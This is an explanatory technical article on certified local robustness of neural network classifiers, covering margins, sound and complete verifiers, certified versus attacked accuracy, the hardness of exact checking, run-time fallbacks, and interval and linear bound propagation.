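# Certified local robustness of neural networks: training for it and certifying it at run time

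## Local robustness and what a certificate guarantees

Certified local robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the label a neural network gives it. Researchers began to seek such guarantees after learning in the early 2010s that small changes to an input could fool a classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by adding a small malicious change to its input, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Such changes can be invisible on a display or inaudible through a loudspeaker. They matter most where a network's output guides action, as in driving, medical imaging or aircraft collision avoidance.

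A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of pixel brightness values, and the classes might be cat, dog and truck. A neural network does this in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. If the logits are 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and −2.0 for truck, the prediction is cat. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 0.3.

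An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier's prediction changes. Brau and colleagues point out that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Testing a network on noisy pictures therefore reveals little about adversarial examples, because random noise produces typical disturbances rather than the worst one.

### From a definition to a minimum margin

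Write F(x) for the class that the network predicts at x, and fix a size ε and a norm, that is, a way of measuring the distance between two inputs. In the definition of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, F is ε-locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The inputs x′ that satisfy the inequality form the perturbation set, which here is a ball of radius ε around x. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so each pixel value may change by up to ε independently of the others. For small colour photographs with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 2/255, which is two of the 255 steps in which a file stores brightness. Even a ball this small contains too many images to check one by one. A 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours has 3,072 numbers, each with up to five permitted values, so the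 number of variants can have more than 2,000 digits.

A proof therefore has to treat the whole ball at once, and the usual way is to restate robustness in terms of margins. Let y be the class predicted at x, and write f for the logits. For every other class k, consider the smallest value that the difference f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) takes anywhere in the perturbation set:

m_k = min over x′ in the perturbation set of ( f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) ).

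If m_k is positive for every k, then class y scores highest everywhere in the ball and the prediction is locally robust. If some m_k is negative, the point where the minimum occurs is an adversarial example. A value of exactly zero is a tie, which a careful checker treats as a failure. In the example above, if the worst permitted change leaves cat 0.05 ahead of dog and further ahead of truck, the prediction is robust, but only just. Li, Xie and Li (2020) pose the problem in this form in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The form is practical because proving robustness requires only a proven positive lower bound on each m_k, not the exact minimum. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, describes this as a reduction from infinitely many inputs to a finite set of inequalities.

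Li and colleagues define the margin from the true label of x, while *TorchLean* defines it from the label the network predicts, a difference that is easy to miss in the notation. On a test set, where both labels are available, the choice only affects how results are counted. In a running system the true label is unknown, so only the second margin can be computed.

A classifier cannot be locally robust at every input unless it gives the same answer to everything, a limit that *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) states in its first sentence. Any other classifier has decision boundaries, and inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary have neighbours with a different label. The field therefore certifies individual predictions rather than whole classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a weaker guarantee that requires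 far less computation. The guarantee bounds how often certification fails across the distribution of test inputs, but does not identify the inputs on which certification fails.

### Verifiers, certificates and radii

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius ε, and tries to prove that the network is ε-locally robust at that input. If it succeeds, it outputs the proof, called a certificate, which covers only that one prediction. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input where the network is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input where the network is robust. Any input that a complete verifier cannot certify therefore has an adversarial example within ε. Li and colleagues describe these properties in terms of diagnostic tests, where a sound verifier has no false positives and a complete one has no false negatives.

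Unsoundness is a much more serious failure than incompleteness. An incomplete verifier is less useful because it fails to certify some inputs at which the network is robust. But if a verifier is unsound, users can't rely on any of its certificates, because they can't tell which ones are false. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) therefore makes soundness a precondition for a certifier to be of any practical use. Some methods relax soundness in a controlled way. A probabilistic verifier may certify a non-robust input, but only with a probability below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. This probability comes from the verifier's random draws and does not depend on the input.

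Often the goal is to find the certified radius at x, which is the perturbation size up to which a certificate holds there. This radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, and the best possible certificate would give exactly that distance. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can find a radius by bisection. It tests some ε, then tries a smaller value if the proof fails or a larger one if it succeeds, halving the remaining range each time. Ten calls to the verifier narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the starting range. Each call may take a lot of computation, however, and some of the methods below compute a radius directly.

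### Two accuracies from ten inputs

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε, which some papers call verified robust accuracy, is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at ε. Researchers also report accuracy under attack, the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a particular attack program fails to change the classification. The three figures differ on the ten invented test inputs below.

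| Inputs | Correct label? | Does the attack succeed? | Certificate at ε? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 and 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | yes | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%, because eight of the ten labels are correct. Certified accuracy is 50%, which excludes input 9 because its label is wrong, even though it has a certificate. Accuracy under attack is 60%. The quantity of interest is the share of inputs that are both correctly labeled and truly robust. It is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether input 6 is robust. The attack found no adversarial example for that input, but the verifier did not prove that none exists.

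*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) observes that, given a sound verifier, accuracy under attack can never fall below certified accuracy, since no attack can break an input that has a valid proof. Attacks overestimate robustness when they miss adversarial examples, and verifiers underestimate it when they miss proofs, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. When they are close, it is known almost exactly. For example, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of networks trained for certification, reports 55.99% certified accuracy and 56.10% accuracy under attack for one such network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255.

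Certified accuracy is meaningful only when reported with its radius, ε. At ε = 0, every prediction is robust, so certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. For a given network and verifier, it cannot rise as ε grows. In the same benchmark, one training method reaches a certified accuracy of 64.41% at ε = 2/255 and 35.41% at ε = 8/255, even though Mao and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

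### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, the network mislabels input 9 in the table, and the verifier proves that it gives every nearby input the same wrong label. If a camera system misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80, a certificate for that reading means only that a little dirt on the lens will not change it.

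A certificate could close this gap only with access to the true label at the moment of prediction, and anyone who had that label would not need the classifier. Brau and colleagues judge that no current approach comes close to closing it. Certified accuracy does involve correctness, but it is a statistic about a labelled test set. The certificate that accompanies a live prediction does not show that the prediction is correct. In the ten-input example, the system's operator would see six certificates, one of them attached to an error, and could not tell from the certificates which one it was.

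### Adversarial training, and robustness without proof

The most familiar way of making a network harder to fool yields no certificates at all. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to minimise the worst loss within reach of an attacker:

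min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed perturbations δ. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem and the inner maximisation is the attacker's. If a network really had a tiny loss at the inner maximum for some input, no allowed perturbation could fool it there. Mądry and colleagues stress this, and they are right about the formula.

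Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of computing it exactly. The search starts at a random point in the ball, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the point back if it leaves the ball, and repeats. The training step then updates the weights on the perturbed input that the search found. The loss at any point in the ball is at most the maximum over the ball, so adversarial training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Even when that bound is small, the loss may be large at a point the search did not reach.

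Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was likely to miss inputs with much higher loss. For each of five test images, they started the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that the experiment does not exclude isolated maxima with much higher loss. Against the strongest of the attacks they tried, their networks achieved more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 46% on CIFAR-10.

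*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that does not need to be tuned to each defence. In 48 of 49 cases, it lowered an empirical defence's accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper. The drop exceeded 10% in 13 cases and 30% in eight. Many networks kept much of their resistance, so these results do not show that adversarial training fails. But unlike certified accuracy, accuracy under attack is provisional, because a later attack can lower it.

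Being robust and being certifiable are therefore independent properties. For example, suppose a linear classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. Moving the input by a Euclidean distance r changes the score by at most 5r, since 5 is the length of the weight vector (3, 4), so an input with a score of 0.05 is exactly 0.05/5 = 0.01 from the decision boundary. This classifier can be certified exactly by hand, but if most inputs have scores that small, it isn't robust and the certified distances are too small to be of much use.

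The opposite case, a network that is robust but cannot be proved so, is harder to exhibit because without a proof nobody can be sure that the network is robust. The best evidence is indirect. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured 88.67% clean accuracy and, at ε = 2/255, 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. They then ran a complete verifier on the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none, so their table gives the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. The network with the best certified accuracy in the same comparison, 64.41%, was trained for certification, yet it looked less robust under attack, with 67.69% accuracy, and its clean accuracy was 78.82%.

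I would not read the zero as a fact about the first network alone, though.

Ten images are a small sample, and a complete verifier would eventually settle each one, so the figure also depends on the time limit. Exact checking can succeed on smaller networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact verifier that checked the full test set in about ten hours on eight processors for two of its networks. On another network, the verifier ran out of time on 372 inputs that an earlier, incomplete method had certified.

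### Why exact checking is hard

These timeouts are consistent with theory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding exactly whether some input in a given region leads a ReLU network to an output in a given region is NP-complete. Searching for an adversarial example is a problem of this form. Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check once proposed. The NP-complete ones are the hardest of these, because a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

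Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", comes out true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes the value of that clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A final node adds the results for the n clauses, and its value can reach n exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A program that could quickly decide whether any input makes the output n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

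Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the details of this proof and repaired them, so the result stands. Their repair also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero. Once this pattern is fixed, the network becomes linear and the remaining problem is easy, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. For the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked, with 300 ReLUs each, that is about 10⁹⁰. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, over any input region that contains an open set, as every ball of positive radius does.

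Proving robustness means proving that no adversarial example exists, so it is the complement of the NP problem of deciding whether one does. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the precise term, coNP-complete. The literature usually calls both problems NP-complete, and the practical consequences are the same.

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Li and colleagues report that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. Both results concern the worst case over all networks, and some networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues were able to prove properties of their 300-ReLU networks because many ReLUs never needed a case split. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that the ℓ∞ problem is solvable in polynomial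 time for purely linear networks. Difficulty therefore depends on the network, and whoever trains the network has some control over how hard it is to verify.

### Three families of methods

Three families of methods exploit that choice. The first propagates bounds. During training, the loss includes an estimate of the worst case computed from lower and upper limits on every neuron. At run time, a verifier computes new limits for each input and checks that the margin stays positive. The second builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Training controls that constant while enlarging the margins, and at run time the margin divided by a multiple of the constant gives a certified radius after a single pass through the network. The third, randomized smoothing, trains a base classifier to label noisy copies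 of its inputs. At run time, the system labels many noisy copies of each new input, returns the majority vote, and derives a radius from the size of the majority. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) makes the main distinction between these methods in the kind of certificate they provide. Smoothing provides a probabilistic certificate, while neural network verifiers provide deterministic ones, as do Lipschitz bounds when the constant is a proven upper bound.

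## Setting the requirement: which perturbations to cover and what to do without a certificate

Before choosing among these families of methods, the builder of a classifier has to decide which perturbations the certificates should cover and what the system should do with an input that gets no certificate. In practice, the method often determines the norm used to measure perturbations, so a builder who picks the method first may end up with a guarantee about the wrong kind of perturbation. Smoothing with Gaussian noise naturally gives certificates in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. An ℓ2 ball limits the total size of the change, however it is distributed. Bound propagation usually works in the ℓ∞ norm, which suits changes that can alter every pixel slightly.

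### Converting between norms

For a change δ to an input with d values, the two norms are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For a given ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is largest when every value changes by the same amount, and it then equals the ℓ∞ norm times the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore lie 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from its centre in ℓ2, so an ℓ2 certificate covers the whole ball only if its radius is at least 1.74. A common ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14. That radius allows every value to change by about 0.65 of a brightness step (1/255), twenty values to change by 8 steps each, or a single value to change by 36 steps.

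ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Change per value if spread evenly | ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

An ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet and one of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 allow nearly the same change per input value when the change is spread evenly over the image, although the first radius is seven times as large. On CIFAR-10, the two common requirements are an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and neither implies the other. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of 36/255. Certified accuracies in different norms are therefore not comparable.

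The data also limit the radius. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different labels can both be robust at ε only if they lie more than 2ε apart. If an image of a 4 and an image of a 9 are at distance 2, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at radius 1 around each. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) cites a robustness claim for MNIST at a radius much larger than the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour from another class. Measuring those distances before choosing ε would show that such a requirement can't be met.

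### What the check proves about an altered input

The verifier examines clean inputs when it is run on a test set, but an attacker may already have altered the input that a running system receives. Suppose the original input x and the received input x̃ differ by at most ε. The system receives only x̃, so it cannot determine whether anyone has tampered with it.

Suppose an attack of size at most ε changes x to x̃, and the verifier certifies x̃ at ε. Then every input within ε of x̃ has the same label as x̃. This includes x, so F(x̃) = F(x). An attack of this size therefore either leaves the label unchanged or produces an input that fails the check. Wong and Kolter (2017) noted in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that a check using their bounds misses no adversarial example within the norm ball, though it also flags some harmless inputs.

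This conclusion is about the label and does not establish whether anyone altered the input. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) states that a run-time certificate can guarantee that an attacker did not manipulate the input. That claim is too strong, because an input can pass after a harmless alteration or after an attacker has moved it by more than ε. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states more accurately that certificates cannot distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because adversarial examples can also be certified.

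A certificate for an input x does not guarantee one for an altered version x̃. Moving x by 0.3 can bring it up to 0.3 closer to a decision boundary. If x was 0.5 from the boundary, x̃ may be only 0.2 from it, and a check at ε = 0.3 then fails even though x would have passed. An input keeps its label and its certificate under every attack up to ε only if the network is robust within a radius of 2ε around it and the verifier is precise enough to prove robustness at the altered point. Certified accuracy at ε on clean images can therefore overstate how often the system will return a certified answer under attack.

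Leino and colleagues show that if two inputs at most ε apart both pass a check at radius ε/2, they must have the same label, because the midpoint between them lies within ε/2 of each and so shares the label of both. But this protects the original label only if the original input would also have passed. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with class A to the right of 0 and class B to the left, and ε is 1. An attacker moves an input from 0.1 to −0.6, which changes its label from A to B. The new point passes a check at radius 0.5 but fails one at the full ε.

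*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* uses the same factor of two in reverse. Any system that may refuse inputs and resists attacks up to ε can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and resists attacks up to ε/2. For each input, the classifier searches the surrounding ball of radius ε/2 for a point that the original system accepts, and returns that point's label. The search is far too slow to use, but the construction shows that allowing refusals can at most double the radius achievable in principle.

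All this assumes that the perturbation set also contains the reverse of every change the attacker can make. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives text as a counterexample. If an attacker may insert words, recovering the original requires deleting words, so the run-time check has to cover deletions. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that count edits instead. In the standard edit distance, an insertion reverses a deletion and one substitution reverses another, so the symmetry argument applies again.

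### Forced refusals and certified errors

An attacker who cannot change the label within ε can still try to remove the certificate, which often takes a smaller change. Lorenz and colleagues analyse how this could affect the rest of the system. A sticker on a road sign might make every passing self-driving car hand control back to its driver. A fragment of code in many apps might send more of them to an app store's human reviewers than the reviewers can handle. In their experiments, an attacker who interfered with training reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points on inputs that carried a chosen mark. That attack requires access to the model or its training data, but an attacker without such access can still try to remove the certificate for a single input by pushing it towards a decision boundary.

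Attacks larger than ε can do worse, because the received input x̃ may have a wrong label and a valid certificate. The check does force the attacker to make a larger change. If the original input x is robust up to distance r and x̃ has a different label certified at ε, the ball of radius r around x cannot overlap the ball of radius ε around x̃, so the attacker has moved the input by at least r + ε. For example, if x is 0.2 from the decision boundary and the check uses ε = 0.5, the smallest successful change rises from just over 0.2 to at least 0.7.

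However, a change can be large in the chosen norm yet hard to see. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made large but smooth changes to images, which a certified classifier then mislabelled and certified. They call these certificates spoofed but stress that each one is technically correct. A user could not always have spotted the altered images by their small radii. On CIFAR-10, with smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.5, the mean certified radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for altered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues say the altered images had larger radii on average across their models, but on ImageNet this was true only at the lowest noise level, where the means were 0.31 for altered images and 0.30 for natural ones. At 0.5, the altered images averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61.

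Even without an attacker, many certified predictions can be wrong. In an ImageNet experiment in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, smoothing certified 70.06% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but its certified accuracy was 56.08%, so one certificate in five belonged to a misclassified image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry about what users expect when they read that robustness is "guaranteed". A display that reads "label stable to ℓ2 changes of 0.14" is clumsier than one that reads "verified", but much harder to misunderstand.

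### Responding to an uncertified input

A system can respond to an uncertified input by abstaining, switching to a safe action, passing the input to a person, or returning the label with a warning. Lorenz and colleagues sort such fallbacks by what they sacrifice. A simpler and more robust model, or a set of hand-written rules, always gives an answer, but usually a worse one. Refusing a login, stopping a car, running a more precise verifier or asking a person avoids acting on an unproved label at the price of delay or extra resources. If a is the share of inputs without a certificate, the average cost per input is

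c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

Suppose the network and its check take 5 milliseconds per input, and a person takes 5 seconds to handle each input that isn't certified. If 2% of inputs are uncertified, the average time per input is 105 milliseconds. If 30% are, roughly the share that smoothing left uncertified in the ImageNet experiment, the average is 1.5 seconds and the person has become the bottleneck. An attacker who can raise the share of uncertified inputs can therefore overload the system without changing any labels.

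Most uncertified labels may well be correct, and each refusal of a correct label is a false alarm. Let q be the probability that an uncertified label is wrong, H the harm of acting on a wrong label, and C the burden of using the fallback, measured in the same units as H. If the fallback resolves the case correctly, refusing is worthwhile when C is less than q · H. For example, if one uncertified label in fifty is wrong, a one-minute human review is worthwhile only where an error does more harm than the loss of fifty minutes of the reviewer's time. A spam filter might therefore deliver a doubtful message with a warning, while a face-recognition lock should stay shut and ask for a code. This calculation no longer holds under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs and q can approach 1, and a warning that nobody acts on then provides no protection.

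False alarms have two causes, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the network is robust at the input but an incomplete verifier cannot prove it. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Păsăreanu, 2022) uses an exact check to avoid these alarms, because resorting to a fail-safe is highly undesirable in an autonomous system. In other cases the label is correct but the input lies within ε of a decision boundary. Even an exact verifier will raise an alarm here, so the builder has to retrain the network or accept a smaller ε.

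The same problem arises when a monitor checks a car's actions instead of a network's labels. In *Certified Control* (2021), the car's controller must supply evidence that a proposed action is safe. The monitor may intervene even when the action is safe, because a bug kept the controller from producing good evidence. The paper defends this as reasonable because the car's code has failed. That defence is weaker for a robustness check, because a certificate can be missing even when nothing is faulty.

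The fallback needs its own safety case. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot that must interrupt a movement while carrying a mug. Setting the mug down is safe only if a suitable surface is within reach, and a sensor fault that undermines the original decision may also undermine the fallback. Stopping safely does not complete the task, so the robot must check its surroundings again before it proposes another action. Some conditions call for a fallback regardless of the individual certificates. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that triggers a "minimum risk manoeuvre" when conditions such as extreme weather fall outside the range that the certification covered.

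### Changes that norm balls leave out

Many ordinary changes to a picture are large in norm but barely affect what a person sees. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full scale moves the image by about 25 brightness steps in ℓ∞ and by 5.5 in ℓ2. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can swap dark for light along every sharp edge. A sticker leaves most pixels unchanged but can change the rest by any amount. Ghiasi and colleagues list colour shifts, rotations and translations among the known ways to fool a classifier with changes that are not small in norm.

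It is better to replace the ball with a set that fits the change than to enlarge the ball, and the definition of local robustness allows this. An ℓ2 ball of radius 5.5 around a foggy, low-contrast photograph can contain a uniformly grey image, and a classifier should not have to give both images the same label.

Brightness is the easiest case because a single number describes the shift. If the shift comes in whole steps, up to 25 in either direction, the network can classify all 51 versions. For continuous shifts, ordinary ℓ2 certificates can cover the range piece by piece. On CIFAR-10, a certificate of radius 36/255 covers shifts of up to 0.65 steps in either direction. About 40 evenly spaced certificates, all for the same label, therefore prove robustness over the whole range.

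Rotation also has a single parameter, the angle, but pixel values change unevenly as a picture turns. A proof therefore needs a bound on how much the image can change, in norm, for each small change of angle. The symmetry argument also needs care, because rotation pushes corners out of the frame and blurs pixels together. Turning the received image back does not restore the original exactly, so a run-time check has to allow for the lost information.

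Separate certificates exist for patches. A 5 by 5 patch fits into a 32 by 32 image in only 784 positions, but its contents can be anything, so checking examples is not enough. The symmetry argument applies here unchanged, because if two images differ only inside one small square, either could be the altered version of the other. Some defences certify recovery, meaning that no patch can change the final label, while others certify detection, meaning that any patch that changes the label triggers a warning. Detection alone still lets an attacker force a fallback by triggering the warning. *CrossCert* (2024) therefore defines a stricter property, "unwavering" certification, under which every patched version of an image keeps the same label and none triggers a warning.

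## Checking a trained network by bounding its outputs

Once the perturbation set is fixed, certifying a prediction means proving a positive lower bound on each margin over that set. The deterministic verifiers described here all do this for a network that is already trained, and they differ in how much computation they spend on tightening the bound. A small example shows what the extra computation buys. Suppose a network with one input and two ReLUs has the margin

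m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5),

and the perturbation set is the interval from −1 to 1. The margin is 1 up to x = −0.5, falls steadily to 0.5 at x = 0, and stays at 0.5 from there on. Its minimum is 0.5, so the prediction is robust. A graph makes this obvious for one input, but nobody can draw the graph for 3,072 inputs.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest method. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. For a linear layer z = Wx + b, it is convenient to describe the input intervals by their centres c and radii r. The output intervals then have

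centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, every input deviates in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to the two ends of each interval.

In the example, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The first ReLU receives values between −1 and 1, and the second receives values between −0.5 and 1.5. Their outputs lie in [0, 1] and [0, 1.5], with centres 0.5 and 0.75. The last layer adds the first output to 1 and subtracts the second, which gives centre 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and radius 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The lower bound on the margin is 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5, which is negative, so IBP issues no certificate.

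A margin of −0.5 would require the first ReLU to output 0, which happens only when x is at most 0, and the second to output 1.5, which happens only at x = 1. IBP allows this combination because it treats the two intervals as independent. The same loss of precision occurs even without ReLUs. Suppose each layer of a linear network replaces a pair of numbers with their sum and difference. Two such layers double the original pair, but IBP multiplies the radius by 4. After ten layers, the true radius has grown 32-fold and IBP's radius 1,024-fold.

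IBP takes little compute, about two matrix products per layer where an ordinary prediction needs one. Although its bounds are loose, the best current methods of certified training rely on it, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes.

### Lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the neurons before it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that CROWN, DeepPoly and several other verifiers are versions of this idea.

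Let z be the input to a ReLU, with known limits l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and a linear function describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, it is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin.

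The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the layer's inputs, and therefore in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step for each earlier layer gives a lower bound w·x + b that is linear in the network's input x. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of this bound is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

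In the example, ReLU(x) has a positive weight, so αx replaces it. ReLU(x + 0.5) has a negative weight, and its upper line, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, is 0.75(x + 1). Therefore

m(x) ≥ 1 + αx − 0.75(x + 1) = 0.25 + (α − 0.75)x.

The minimum of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is 0.25 − |α − 0.75|. With α = 1 the bound is 0, which improves on IBP but still does not prove robustness, because a margin of zero is a tie.

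The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier also has to bound the input of every hidden neuron. It can run a separate backward pass for each neuron, but Salman and colleagues note that a practical network may have millions of them. Errors also accumulate, because a loose range in an early layer puts the lines further apart, which loosens the ranges in later layers.

### Choosing the slopes

Early methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ used the same slope for the lower and upper lines. For the first ReLU in the example that slope is 0.5, which again gives a bound of 0. CROWN and DeepPoly choose a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here the areas are equal, but a slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.5 and a slope of 1 gives a bound of 0. The area rule is applied to each neuron separately, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's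 output.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for better slopes without risking a false certificate. The method α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. In the example, it moves α from 1 to 0.75, where the terms in x cancel and the bound reaches 0.25, which is positive, so the prediction now has a certificate. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises the ranges of hidden neurons together with the final bound, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

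A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard solvers find the exact optimum. It can impose both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z on a ReLU's output a, together with the upper line, instead of using only one lower line. The three inequalities form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU.

The linear program minimises 1 + a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs in the example. Its minimum is 0.25, at x = 0, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.75. The real network cannot produce these values, because its second ReLU outputs 0.5 at x = 0. The best slope gives the same bound because the two methods are linked by duality. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimum, and Salman and colleagues show that the backward pass amounts to one particular setting of the dual's variables. Better slopes bring the backward pass's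 bound closer to the linear program's minimum.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The true minimum is 0.5, so even an exact solution of this linear program misses half of the margin. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each non-linear function separately in a convex region, because none can give a better bound than the tightest such regions allow. They also proved that the dual of the original problem gives the same bound, even though it does not relax the ReLUs.

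To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the linear programs for every neuron of several networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of their results for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, restated as percentage accuracies. They gave the exact solver up to an hour per problem.

| Training | ε | Accuracy under attack | Certified, fast bound | Certified, best linear program | Certified, exact solver |
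|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63 | 0.61 | 2.05 | 5.96 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 84.14 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 |
| Linear bounds in the loss | 0.1 | 86.61 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 |

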